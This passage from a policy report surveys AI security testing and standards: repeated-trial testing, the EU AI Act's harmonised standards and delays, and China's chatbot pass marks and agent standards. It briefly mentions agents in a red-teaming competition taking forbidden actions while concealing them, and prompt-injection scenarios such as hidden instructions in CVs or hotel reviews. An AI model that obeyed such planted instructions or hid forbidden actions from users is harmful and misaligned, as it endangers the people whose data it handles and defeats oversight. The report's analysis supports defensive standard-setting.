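Testers can make the opposite mistake by trying an attack only once. If an attack works half the time, trying it five times instead of once cuts the chance of missing it from 50% to about 3% (0.5^5 ≈ 0.03). A supplier that reports trying 300 different attacks once each has tested a wider range than one that reports trying 60 attacks five times each, but it is more likely to have missed attacks that work only sometimes. The hospital should ask for both the number of attacks and the number of tries per attack.

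If an agent completes an ordinary task with probability p, it completes it k times in a row with probability p^k, provided the runs are independent. At 90%, it completes the task eight times in a row only 43% of the time.

Two agents with the same average success rate can also fail in different ways. One might fail on a random tenth of its runs, whatever the task, while another might always succeed at nine kinds of referral and always fail at the tenth. Both score 90%, but if each task is run eight times, the random agent succeeds every time on 43% of tasks and the consistent one on 90%. The hospital could send the kind of referral the consistent agent fails at to a nurse, but she would have to check all of the random agent's work.

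These repeat tests take little effort because they reuse existing tasks, but they measure only one part of reliability. An agent that gives the same answer eight times may still behave differently when a clinic changes its letterhead or the supplier updates the model.

### Certifying the organisation

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for organisations to establish, run and continually improve an AI management system, meaning policies, responsibilities and procedures rather than software (ISO/IEC, 2023). Its early clauses cover the organisation's circumstances, the needs of interested parties and the role of its leaders (ISO/IEC, *Information technology*, 2023). The standard became available as a European Standard in 2026, in Slovenia through SIST (2026). According to the certification company DQS, the number of certified organisations is still growing.

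An auditor might ask who decides that a model is ready for release, how the company assesses risks and what it does after a failure. A company that can't answer these questions probably doesn't test its products well. But two developers could both hold the certificate even if 0.5% of attacks succeed against one developer's agent and 8.5% succeed against the other's.

Certification bodies sell certification of a management system separately from technical assessment of a product's design. BSI (2025), for example, lists them as two services in its brochure for ISO/IEC 42001.

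### Why few standards set a pass mark

China has numerical pass marks for some tests of generative AI, but most standards bodies have avoided them for language models. Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, but it too gives no figure.

A single limit for all chatbots would be too strict for some uses and unsafe for others, partly because the harm from a failure depends on what the system can do, as with the council's planning chatbot. ISO/IEC calls the evaluation of robustness "case-specific" for this reason.

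An attack success rate also means little without a description of the test that produced it. Attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0.5% of attempts in the competition and 2.5% of attempts when the collected attacks were rerun. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rates were 8.5% and 45%. Each model's rate was about five times higher in the reruns because every collected attack had already worked on at least one model. If a standard set a limit of 2%, Opus would pass one test and fail the other. The committee would have to specify the attacks, the attackers' knowledge, the number of tries and what counts as success.

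Success is easier to define for a medical scan than for a conversation, because doctors can usually determine whether a tumour is present. In the competition, software could check whether an agent had taken a forbidden action, but judges had to score how well the reply concealed it on a scale from 0 to 10. Dziemian and colleagues based the passing score of 7 on earlier contests and did not tune it on their own data; a different threshold would have changed the published rates.

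Tests also become less useful over time. CAISI argues that security evaluations have to keep changing because real attackers adapt their methods to each target. A standards committee that published its test attacks in an annex would also show criminals which attacks everyone else had tested.

### Process requirements or measured thresholds

Because of these difficulties, standards for language models mostly specify procedures for companies to follow, without setting the results their systems should achieve. This keeps the text from going out of date. Procedures also cover things that a score leaves out, such as who can switch the agent off at the weekend. A good procedure also requires the company to test the next version of a system, which matters because a score describes only one version on one day.

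The argument for thresholds is that buyers care about what a product does. A rate of 8.5% is 17 times a rate of 0.5%, and no description of the two developers' procedures would have revealed that difference. Even imperfect measurements can be useful. Opus was the most resistant model in both the competition and the reruns, although its rate changed fivefold. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the weakest in the competition, but two other models did worse in the reruns. Comparing models on the same test therefore seems more reliable than comparing a model with a fixed number, at least when the differences are large. However, such a comparison doesn't show whether even the best model is good enough.

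The draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 requires the organisation to set a threshold before the assessment, justify it in writing and then judge the system against it, but the draft gives no figures. For one family of methods, the tester estimates the probability that the system will violate a robustness requirement and compares that probability with a limit fixed in advance.

Requiring a company to say in advance what would count as failing is stricter than only requiring it to test. But a company that wants to pass can choose a lenient threshold and write a short justification for it. The draft also lets the company wait until the design stage to choose the threshold and take the system's baseline performance into account, which makes it tempting to set the threshold just below that baseline. An outside assessor could object to a weak justification, but ISO provides no number to cite.

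The buyer is often in a better position to set the limit, because it knows how much harm a failure would do. If the hospital expects 20 malicious referrals a year and could accept one successful attack a year, it can tolerate a success rate of 5% per email. If it expects 200, the limit is 0.5%, and the supplier would need about 600 independent tests with no successful attacks to support a claim that the system meets it. The hospital could relax the limit if the agent had access to fewer records, since each successful attack would then do less harm. These estimates would be rough, but they would tie the limit to consequences that matter to the hospital.

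For narrow tasks, such as finding tumours in scans from a known type of machine, standards committees could reasonably go further and set minimum scores, because experts can agree on the inputs and the right answers. For agents that read whatever strangers send them, requiring suppliers to publish test results would probably be more useful than setting a fixed pass mark. Each supplier would have to state how many different attacks it tried, how often it repeated each one, what the attackers knew, which safeguards were on, and whether it counted attacks that the user could have noticed. A hospital could then set its own limit, and it could see a seventeenfold difference between two suppliers that had followed the same protocol and held the same certificate.

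## How European standards give effect to the EU AI Act

A job applicant rejected by a program has no contract with the program's maker, so they cannot bargain over test results as a hospital can with its supplier. The EU AI Act protects people in this position. It classes software that ranks job applicants as "high-risk", along with many systems for schools, border control and medical devices. Providers, the companies that put these systems on the market, will have to make them accurate, robust and secure. The Act leaves the technical details to harmonised standards. Most of these are late, which is largely why, in July 2026, EU lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties by 12 to 16 months.

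### From a legal duty to a standard

The AI Act follows an approach that much EU product law has used since 1985, in which the legislature sets essential requirements and standards bodies supply the technical detail. For example, the Act requires an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity, but a company that sells software for ranking CVs can't tell from that word whether the software has to resist 90% or 99.9% of CVs with hidden instructions.

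The European Commission starts the process by sending a formal request to one or more of the three European standards bodies, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. For the AI Act it chose CEN and CENELEC, whose joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts the standards. In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission said that seven of its officials were following JTC 21 as observers. They explain the law and point out problems early, but they don't vote or write the text.

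Once the national bodies have approved a standard, the Commission assesses it against a checklist. For example, the text should be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and different testers should be able to reproduce the tests. If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal, and the presumption of conformity begins. If the Munich company followed a cited cybersecurity standard, it would be presumed to meet the Act's cybersecurity requirements, but it would still have to show that its training data were suitable.

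A provider does not have to follow the standards, but it then has to convince the authorities that it complies without relying on them. If the Commission refuses to cite a standard, it can write "common specifications", which have the same legal effect as a cited standard. In February it had no plans to write any. Member states and the European Parliament can object to a standard after it is cited, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the citation.

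### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 requires a system to perform consistently in accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout its life. The provider must state in the instructions how accurate the system is and the measures used to assess it. An employer buying CV software can then compare it with a rival product, if both providers chose the same measures.

To be robust, a system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those caused by its interaction with people or other systems. Backup systems are one way to achieve this. Providers must also deal with feedback loops in systems that keep learning. If the CV software recommends mostly engineers from one university and then retrains on the employer's hiring decisions, it may learn from its own earlier preference.

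The cybersecurity paragraph is the most specific and covers attempts by outsiders to change how a system behaves or what it produces. Where appropriate, providers must take measures against data poisoning, model poisoning (tampering with ready-made components that developers build on), inputs designed to cause mistakes, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model.

The Council of the EU's *Harmonised standards in support of AI Act* lists five foundational standards that JTC 21 is developing. More specialised standards will supplement them. The table shows the progress of each foundational standard as of early December 2026. "prEN" marks a draft European Standard.

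| Standard | Main subject in the Act | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| EN 18286, quality management system | Article 17: how a provider organises its work | Published in July 2026, cited on 14 October |
| prEN 18282, cybersecurity | Article 15: cybersecurity | Draft; sent out for comment in May 2026 |
| AI trustworthiness framework | Article 15: accuracy and robustness, among other subjects | Apparently not yet published |
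| AI risk management | Article 9: managing risks | Apparently not yet published |
| Conformity assessment framework | Article 43: checking systems | Apparently not yet published |

CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the quality management standard as the first supporting the Act. The Commission's decision to cite it appeared in the Official Journal on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. No other AI Act standard appears to have been cited there. EN 18286 covers a provider's procedures, so the Munich company could follow it in full and still have no presumption that its software is accurate, robust or secure enough.

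### The draft cybersecurity standard

CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the draft prEN 18282, follows Article 15 closely. For each of the five threats in the Act, it includes measures to prevent, detect, respond to and resolve attacks, and to limit their effects.

Before choosing measures, a provider has to describe the system's circumstances, identify its weaknesses and threats, and decide which risks are relevant. The Munich company might note that strangers write the CVs its model reads and stand to gain a job. It would then choose defences, test them and document the results. The clauses on testing cover red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers, and resistance to poisoning, adversarial inputs and leaks of confidential information. They also cover what testers should assume an attacker knows, when in a system's life to test, and acceptance criteria, for which ETSI's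 EN 304 223 has no comparable provisions.

CEN-CENELEC intend the draft to give "objective criteria" for deciding whether a solution is good enough, but they accept that techniques are more mature for some kinds of system than for others. A provider who can't reasonably use a technique may substitute another measure and justify it in the technical documentation. This flexibility is hard to avoid while some attacks have no complete remedy, but it means two providers could follow the same standard and reach quite different levels of protection.

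The draft defines direct and indirect prompt injection, neither of which Article 15 names, but it devotes only about one of its roughly 55 pages to threats to generative models, compared with more than two to data poisoning. For software that reads CVs, hidden instructions are probably a more common attack than data poisoning, and they are certainly easier, because an applicant needs only a word processor. The clauses on adversarial inputs may also help against hidden instructions, but the draft defines an adversarial example as an input with a small disturbance, which fits a doctored photograph better than a paragraph of white text in a CV.

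The draft also leaves out conventional security such as passwords and servers. A provider will need other standards for those.

### Why the standards are late

The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* records that the Commission made its first request on 22 May 2023. The Commission asked for the standards by 30 April 2025. JTC 21 therefore had about 23 months to write a whole series, roughly half the time ISO and IEC needed for a single guidance document on AI threats.

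The Commission also made the request about a year before the Act was final, so the committee had to start work while lawmakers were still changing the requirements. The Commission did not replace the request with one that matched the adopted law until 2025.

In February 2025, two months before the deadline, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. They found problems with the level of detail, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. The Commission had also decided that an existing international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, couldn't cover quality management because its concept of risk was too different from the Act's. A company's management system can treat a lawsuit or a lost customer as the risk to avoid, while the Act is about harm to people's health, safety and rights. JTC 21 therefore had to produce a separate standard, EN 18286.

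CEN and CENELEC took several steps in late 2025 to speed up their work on AI standards. On 30 September, their technical board stopped registering new AI proposals that the Commission had not requested, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's (ETUC) *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 11* (2025). A new timetable then set strict time limits for resolving comments, as ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) reported.

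The boldest step was to let drafts skip the final vote if the earlier enquiry among national bodies went well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this exceptional and temporary. Comments from the enquiry would have to wait for the next version, so if an expert pointed out that attackers could easily get round one of the tests, the committee would still publish the test and fix it later. The Commission could still refuse to cite the text, but that would lose more time than skipping the vote had saved.

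EN 18286 doesn't seem to have used the shortcut, since iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* records that a formal approval vote closed on 11 June 2026. The Commission cited the standard almost 41 months after the first request. The cybersecurity draft is further behind. It went out for enquiry on 7 May 2026, more than eight months after the due date in iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*. DIN (2026), the German national body, accepted comments until 15 July.

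### The Digital Omnibus and the new dates

On 19 November 2025, the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed postponing the high-risk duties and tying their start to the standards. The duties would have begun 6 or 12 months after the Commission confirmed that adequate support was available, and no later than two final dates. Parliament and the member states kept the final dates but dropped the link to the standards. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) now sets the following timetable.

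| High-risk systems | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems in the Act's Annex III, such as CV-ranking software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under the EU safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for stand-alone systems would have applied. Its recitals, which explain the reasons for a law, cite the late standards and the slow creation of national authorities.

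A fixed date is easier to plan for, but it will apply even if the standards are late. iTeh Standards forecasts that prEN 18282 will be published on 12 January 2027. If the Commission then needs about three months to assess and cite it, as it did with EN 18286, providers of stand-alone systems will have a little under eight months to apply it. Another delay like the one before the enquiry would use up that time. The Commission could publish guidance to fill the gap, as it suggested in February, but guidance doesn't create a presumption of conformity.

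Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly. The Munich company could therefore launch its software in November 2027 and keep selling it without meeting Article 15. The exemption is reasonable for a lift controller that stays the same for 15 years, but companies often retrain AI models, and people are likely to disagree about which changes are significant. The exemption ends on 2 August 2030 for systems meant for public authorities.

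The regulation also removes machinery from the ordinary system. The Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to machinery law, and they must apply by August 2028. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can rely on the standards for the AI Act.

### Why EN 304 223 gives no presumption

ETSI's finished baseline standard, EN 304 223, does not give providers a presumption of conformity with the AI Act. The title "European Standard" describes only how a text was approved. The presumption also requires a Commission request and a citation in the Official Journal for the law in question, and EN 304 223 has neither. In its reply to the Ombudsman, the European Commission explained that an uncited standard has no such legal effect, even if JTC 21 wrote it.

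Some documents that JTC 21 will never submit for citation also provide no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. One is a guide to how the various standards fit together, and StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act* notes that following it will not lead to this presumption.

The Commission probably could not cite EN 304 223 as it stands. In its checklist, the Commission prefers requirements about a product's design and properties to requirements about a company and its staff's competence, whereas ETSI put staff training first among its 13 principles. ETSI also left assessors much room to disagree about what counts as passing.

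### The overlap with the Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act is a 2024 EU law on the security of "products with digital elements", which include most software and connected devices. Its main duties apply from 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's duties for stand-alone systems start to apply. If the Munich company sells its CV software for employers to install, it will have to comply with both laws.

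Lawmakers linked the Cyber Resilience Act and the AI Act so that companies would not have to prove cybersecurity compliance twice. A product counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act if it meets the security requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act and the company's declaration of conformity shows that it also reaches the level of protection in Article 15. This rule was already in the Cyber Resilience Act, and the 2026 regulation copied it into the AI Act to make it more visible, without changing how the two laws interact.

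The link between the two Acts doesn't cover accuracy or the rest of robustness. It also applies only to what the declaration covers, so a company that dealt with encryption and updates but never considered poisoned training data would not qualify. Some AI systems are outside the Cyber Resilience Act. Medical devices, for example, have their own law, so the maker of a tumour-detecting model has to show directly that it meets Article 15.

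Standards for the Cyber Resilience Act are also at an early stage. According to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*, the first appeared on 18 November 2026 and more than 30 others are in preparation. This time ETSI is one of the bodies writing them. The first standard contains general principles for products from door locks to operating systems, so it is unlikely to explain how to test a language model. A company that uses the link between the two Acts will probably still want prEN 18282 for risks specific to AI.

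### Who checks conformity

Companies can sell most stand-alone systems without an outside check. The Munich company will assess its own software, sign a declaration of conformity and put the software on the market. National authorities can investigate later and impose fines. For a large company, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces in a crowd, are the exception, because their providers may assess their own systems only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Otherwise they need a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has approved to do these assessments. For AI inside a product, the provider follows the procedure in the law for that product. For instance, a notified body for medical devices would examine the AI in a scanner along with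 the rest of the machine.

Late standards can therefore create more work for notified bodies. Some product laws let a manufacturer skip the outside check if it has followed harmonised standards. Under the 2026 regulation, a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI can use that option only if harmonised standards or common specifications also cover all the Act's requirements for the AI system itself. If only the cybersecurity standard were missing, the manufacturer would still have to wait for a notified body to carry out the check.

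There may not be enough of these bodies. The 2026 regulation gives no count, but its recitals cite the slow creation of assessment arrangements in the member states as a reason for the postponement. The EU has had such a shortage before. In 2023 it extended the deadlines for older medical devices, partly because notified bodies could not recertify them all in time.

Lawmakers made it easier for bodies to qualify to assess AI. A body that already assesses products can apply once for approval under both the AI Act and the product law, if the product law allows it. It can also start assessing AI before it is approved under the AI Act, provided that its existing approval shows it has the necessary independence and expertise. According to the recitals, this temporary power lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, and the bodies must apply for full approval by 28 January 2028. But the duties for AI in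 products begin six months after that deadline. If national authorities are slow to process the applications, some experienced bodies might have no clear power to assess AI when manufacturers most need them.

Each body must also apply to assess particular kinds of AI. To assess a tumour-detecting model, it would need one code for medical devices and another for systems that process images. Generative AI has its own code. AI agents fall under "other emerging AI technologies", and assessors for that category may be the hardest to find, since few people have tested agents and no cited standard describes how to do so. The number of notified bodies will therefore overstate the capacity to assess any one kind of system.

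### Are private bodies writing the law?

CEN and CENELEC are private organisations, yet their standards will largely determine what "appropriate" means in the AI Act, a law that protects fundamental rights. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman that the Commission allows this without enough transparency. The group wants the public to know which organisation each expert works for, which clients the consultants represent, and what the committees discuss.

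The group argues that if a standard is law, the people who write it should be as open as other lawmakers. It relies on two judgments of the EU's Court of Justice. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the court held that a harmonised standard is part of EU law. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in access to such standards.

The Commission replied that it stays in control because it writes the request, follows the drafting and decides whether to cite the result. It defended the strong presence of companies, partly on the grounds that they will be the main users of the standards. It also said that drafts are not yet law, so the judgments don't require anyone to publish minutes or working papers, and that publishing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

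The Commission has real power because it can refuse to cite a bad standard, and its decision on ISO/IEC 42001 suggests that it is prepared to do so. But it also told the Ombudsman that it may not interfere in a standard's technical content as long as the standard meets the legal requirements. In practice, technical content is hard to separate from policy. For example, whether a CV-screening program may wrongly reject one good applicant in 50 or one in 500 is both a technical setting and a decision about how much unfairness society will accept. Refusing a standard is also harder when the standards are already late, because it would delay them further.

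Corporate Europe Observatory and the Commission disagree about who the committee's experts are. Corporate Europe Observatory counted a majority from companies and consultancies. The Commission cites a 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of respondents. The respondents may differ from the people Corporate Europe Observatory counted, or it may have classed some of the "independents" as consultants. Outsiders can't settle the question, because the committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, and the code of conduct restricts what participants may reveal about one another.

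Groups outside industry have some influence. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group responsible for EN 18286. The consumer organisation ANEC contributed to that standard from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). The EU gives these two groups and their equivalents for trade unions and the environment a total of about €4.2 million a year, which covers their work on standards in every subject. The groups told evaluators that they still found it hard to contribute.

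The public can comment on drafts during the enquiry, but DIN charges at least €149.80 for a copy of prEN 18282. Free access to the final standard comes too late to help people comment on the draft.

The Commission's arguments about control are stronger than its arguments for secrecy. CEN and CENELEC may have a reason to keep drafts behind a paywall because they sell standards, but they don't sell lists of experts and their employers. Publishing such a list would cost little and would let outsiders see whether one company had five people in a working group. On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). She can't force the Commission to act, but most of the standards are still unpublished, so it has time to open up the process before they take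 legal effect.

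## National AI security standards in China and Singapore

China has had a national standard with numerical pass marks for public chatbots since 2025, while European committees are still working out what an "appropriate" level of protection means for AI. A company must satisfy China's internet regulator before launching a public chatbot there. As in China, the government leads this work in Singapore, but it mostly offers companies advice and free testing software. It also trains officials from neighbouring countries.

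### TC260 and the two kinds of national standard

TC260, China's national technical committee on cybersecurity, drafts most of the country's AI security standards. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, place it under the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, data and AI. The agency that assesses a company's chatbot therefore also oversees the committee that writes the standards used to assess it. The European Commission has less control over the private bodies that write its standards.

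Industry still takes part in drafting standards. The main standard for chatbots is GB/T 45654-2025, published in English as the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). Forty-one organisations, all Chinese, drafted it. Of these, 23 (56%) are companies, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei Cloud. The others include universities, laboratories and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Corporate Europe Observatory complained about almost the same share of companies on Europe's AI committee.

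The letters in a standard's code show its legal force. GB, from the Chinese for "national standard", marks a mandatory standard, and GB/T marks a recommended one. Under Article 24 of the National People's Congress' *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2025), network products and services must meet the mandatory requirements of national standards. The law does not require them to meet recommended standards, so on paper the travel company could ignore GB/T 45654.

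### How a recommended standard gains force

Chinese regulations from 2023 require companies to assess and file any generative AI service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. The pseudonymous writer Bit Wise interviewed Chinese lawyers in 2024 who had guided companies through this process, and found in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* that the requirement generally covers every chatbot open to the public.

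The travel company would submit a self-assessment, its service agreement, its rules for labelling data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It would also give officials test accounts so they could try the chatbot before the public did. If they disliked its answers, the company would retrain the model and let them test it again, perhaps several times.

GB/T 45654 is meant to support this filing process and gives companies and officials a common test. Chambers' *Data Protection and Privacy 2025* (2025), a lawyers' guide, explains that the authorities refer to such standards when interpreting and enforcing the rules. A company that ignored the standard would have to persuade officials who probably use it to assess filings.

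Scholars disagree about whether filing amounts to a licence. Legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang reported that, according to lawyers, many companies only had to register their assessments. Matt Sheehan argued that regulators withheld acceptance until the model satisfied them, which makes filing work like a licence. Bit Wise's interviews support Sheehan's view for public chatbots, although the lawyers also described procedures that kept changing and sometimes contradicted one another.

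The Cyberspace Administration of China's *Announcement on Filed Generative AI Services* (2026) reports 1,245 filed services by 31 October 2026, up from 190 in August 2024. The agency accepted 133 of them in September and October. A company whose chatbot uses a model that has already been filed can usually register the chatbot with a local office instead, and companies had registered 955 applications this way. The company must then display the model's name and filing number.

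According to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), the CAC may take down unfiled services, especially large ones, and app stores have to check for compliance before they list a service. The CAC publishes only successful filings, so outsiders can't tell how many companies gave up or how many rounds of retraining the others needed.

### The tests and pass marks

The standard identifies 31 risks in a model's training data or output. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as revealing trade secrets, and seven concern other people's rights. The last two, inaccurate and unhelpful answers, apply to sensitive services such as medical advice. The first 29 make up most of what the standard calls "illegal and unhealthy" information.

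| What the company checks | Minimum sample | Result it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Each data source, before collection and again afterwards | None given | No more than 5% illegal or unhealthy content |
| Filtered training data, checked by people | 4,000 items each of text, images, audio and video | At least 96% acceptable |
| Filtered training data, checked by software | 10% of the data of each type | At least 98% acceptable |
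| The model's answers, checked by people | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| The model's answers, checked by software | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses no more than 5% |

The 5% limit for data sources and the 90% pass mark for answers are requirements in the main text. The other figures come from an appendix of reference methods, so a company can more easily argue for a different test.

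The company draws its test questions from three banks that it builds itself and must update every month. The main bank needs at least 2,000 questions, including at least 50 for each of the 17 risks related to political values and discrimination and at least 20 for each other risk. These minimums total 1,130, so the company can choose the subjects of the remaining 870. The second bank needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the third needs at least 500 that it should answer. The company must also keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords and update it every week.

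Testing both kinds of refusal is sensible, because a chatbot could otherwise avoid objectionable answers by refusing every question about politics. Such a chatbot would fail the second refusal test, which includes questions on China's political system, history and ethnic groups. For a chatbot built for one field, this test may leave out subjects the chatbot doesn't cover. The travel company could have its chatbot refuse questions about the political system, but it would have to add those questions to the bank of questions to refuse.

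A sample of 1,000 questions is large enough to catch most models clearly below the pass mark. A model with 88% acceptable answers would have about a 3% chance of passing one check. But a model can pass overall while failing completely on one subject. If 50 of the 2,000 questions concern invasion of privacy, a random sample of 1,000 will include about 25 of them. A model that got all of these wrong would lose only 2.5 percentage points and could still pass easily.

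Companies could also train their models for the test. The standard suggests improving a model with a bank of risky questions and then retesting it, but it doesn't require the final assessment to use questions the model hasn't seen. The regulator's own trials through the test accounts partly address this, because the company doesn't know what officials will ask.

### Technical security and political content

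The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security". The standard's drafters translated its title as "Basic security requirements", while the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University used "safety" in its English version because most of the text is about preventing unwanted output. Most of the numbers in the standard measure something other than cybersecurity.

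The political risks include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, encouraging separatism and harming the national image. The same group includes terrorism, violence and pornography, which many countries restrict, so an acceptable score does not show how much of a company's effort went into political control. The lawyers Bit Wise interviewed all expected the regulator's tests to focus on content.

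The technical security provisions, which are shorter, require a company to audit its software components for vulnerabilities and inspect its model for backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave when they appear in its input. The company must also keep the systems used to train the model separate from those used to answer customers, reassess the model after important updates, and monitor inputs for injection attacks and attempts to steal data. For models that run on a phone, it must fix security flaws promptly, for example with patches.

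None of these provisions has a pass mark. To check the protection against malicious inputs, an assessor looks for a monitoring system, a detection method and logs. The travel company's chatbot might give acceptable answers to all 1,000 questions and still obey a hidden instruction in a hotel review to send a customer's passport number to a stranger. The reference methods do not require an assessor to try such an attack.

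The standard is stricter than ETSI about recording where data came from. An assessor takes at least 1,000 items that the company collected itself and checks whether each has a collection record, with details such as the time and source. ETSI only recommends that developers record the time, which helps them trace poisoned pages later.

CSET doubts how far the authorities can enforce the stricter measures, given fierce competition and the rapid release of new models in China. In its introduction to the translation, it highlights the rules on personal information and copyright. A company needs people's consent, or another legal ground, to train on their personal information. Companies would find it very hard to meet this rule for billions of web pages, while a regulator can test a chatbot's answers in an afternoon.

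### The framework and the amended law

TC260 and China's computer emergency response centre released the non-binding *AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* in September 2025. It pairs nearly 30 risks with technical countermeasures. For example, developers should be able to return to an earlier version of a model, and companies that deploy a model should check outside tools for vulnerabilities. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* compares the framework to an instruction manual and describes the first version, from 2024, as more like a declaration.

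The framework grades a system's risk by how intelligent it is, what people use it for and how many use it. Regulators in each industry are supposed to adapt these grades. A chatbot that advises on medicines would warrant stricter rules than one that recommends beaches, even if both used the same model.

Some of the framework's countermeasures lack detail. It warns that flaws in an open model can spread to every product built on it, and its remedy is to strengthen assessment of how flaws spread, which Sheehan and Singer call "unsatisfying". That remedy doesn't explain how the travel company could inspect a model it downloaded.

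Sheehan and Singer nevertheless expect China to turn such guidance into binding standards much faster than the United States does. TC260 published a draft plan of the necessary standards four months after the first framework, and some of the standards on labelling AI-generated content were in force by October 2025. Ten days after releasing the second framework, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a standard on grading risks.

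China's amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, is the first version to mention AI. Article 20 commits the state to supporting AI research, computing power and training data, improving ethical norms, and strengthening risk monitoring and security supervision. It imposes no new duty on the travel company. Caixin Global's *China amends cybersecurity law to add first ever AI clause* (2025) interprets the change as a move away from a single comprehensive AI law, which had stalled, towards a more flexible approach.

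The higher fines may matter more to companies. According to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026), the maximum fine for neglecting cybersecurity duties rose from 1 million to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for operators of critical infrastructure when the consequences are especially grave. For other network operators, it rose from 100,000 to 2 million yuan when the consequences are grave, such as a large data leak. A fine of 2 million yuan is still small for a big technology company, and losing permission to operate would harm it far more.

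### China's new standards for agents

The tests in GB/T 45654 suit agents poorly because an agent can do harm without writing an objectionable sentence. In June 2026 China released seven national standards on connecting agents to one another. Li (2026) reported in *China unveils national AI agent standards to accelerate interoperable AI ecosystem* that they cover how agents identify themselves, find each other, work together and use outside tools. Cao (2026) compared the identities to ID cards in *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*. If the travel company's agent booked a room through a hotel's agent, an identity would help the hotel trace a false booking, but it would not stop a genuine agent from making one after reading a hidden instruction.

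The next step is a mandatory standard (GB) rather than a recommended one (GB/T). In July the national standards authority approved a project on basic security requirements for agent applications. Yi (2026), in *Project for world's first mandatory national standard on agent security formally approved*, lists the threats as leaked information, loss of control over permissions, misuse of tools, and agents that stray from the user's intention. The standard covers products for the public. The CAC oversees it, and the state-owned operator China Mobile is leading the drafting with a standards institute and the emergency response centre.

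Yi presents the project as a way to turn the broad red lines of security policy into testable technical requirements while leaving room for innovation. It is also meant to give China more influence over international rules. If the drafters write measurable security requirements, they will have to decide which attacks to try, how often to repeat them and how many may succeed, which GB/T 45654 does not specify.

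Other work is at an earlier stage. TC260's AI working group met in July to discuss security standards for particular sectors (Daily News Digest, *Security standards for AI in six fields soon to open for public comment*, 2026). The industry ministry has proposed standards on how AI agents connect to outside tools (DoNews, *AI agent standards projects move security governance from models to interface protocols*, 2026). In November, 20 organisations, including Huawei, Tencent and Alibaba, launched a voluntary pact on agents (People's Daily Online, *A self-discipline pact for secure connections between AI agents*, 2026).

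A new national plan would also extend assessment and filing to agents and to models that run on users' devices. Zhao Jingwu, a law scholar at Beihang University, argues in Legal Daily's *Allocating cybersecurity duties reasonably in the use of AI agents* (2026) that current duties fall too heavily on developers and service providers. A user may grant an agent too many permissions, and an attacker may plant malicious text on a page the agent reads. Zhao would divide duties according to who can control the risk, and wants companies to keep logs so that courts can determine what happened.

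Zhao's principle is fair, but it could be unfair in practice because a customer may click "allow" without understanding that the agent can now spend money. He recognises this and proposes that providers explain the real risk of each permission in simple language. A safer default, such as a low spending limit, would protect even customers who don't read the explanation.

### Singapore's guidelines

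In Singapore, the travel company could launch its chatbot without filing anything with the Cyber Security Agency (CSA). In October 2024, the agency published two voluntary documents, guidelines on securing AI systems and a companion guide of practical measures. They cover a system's whole life, from planning to disposal, according to the agency's *Launch of Guidelines and Companion Guide on Securing Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024).

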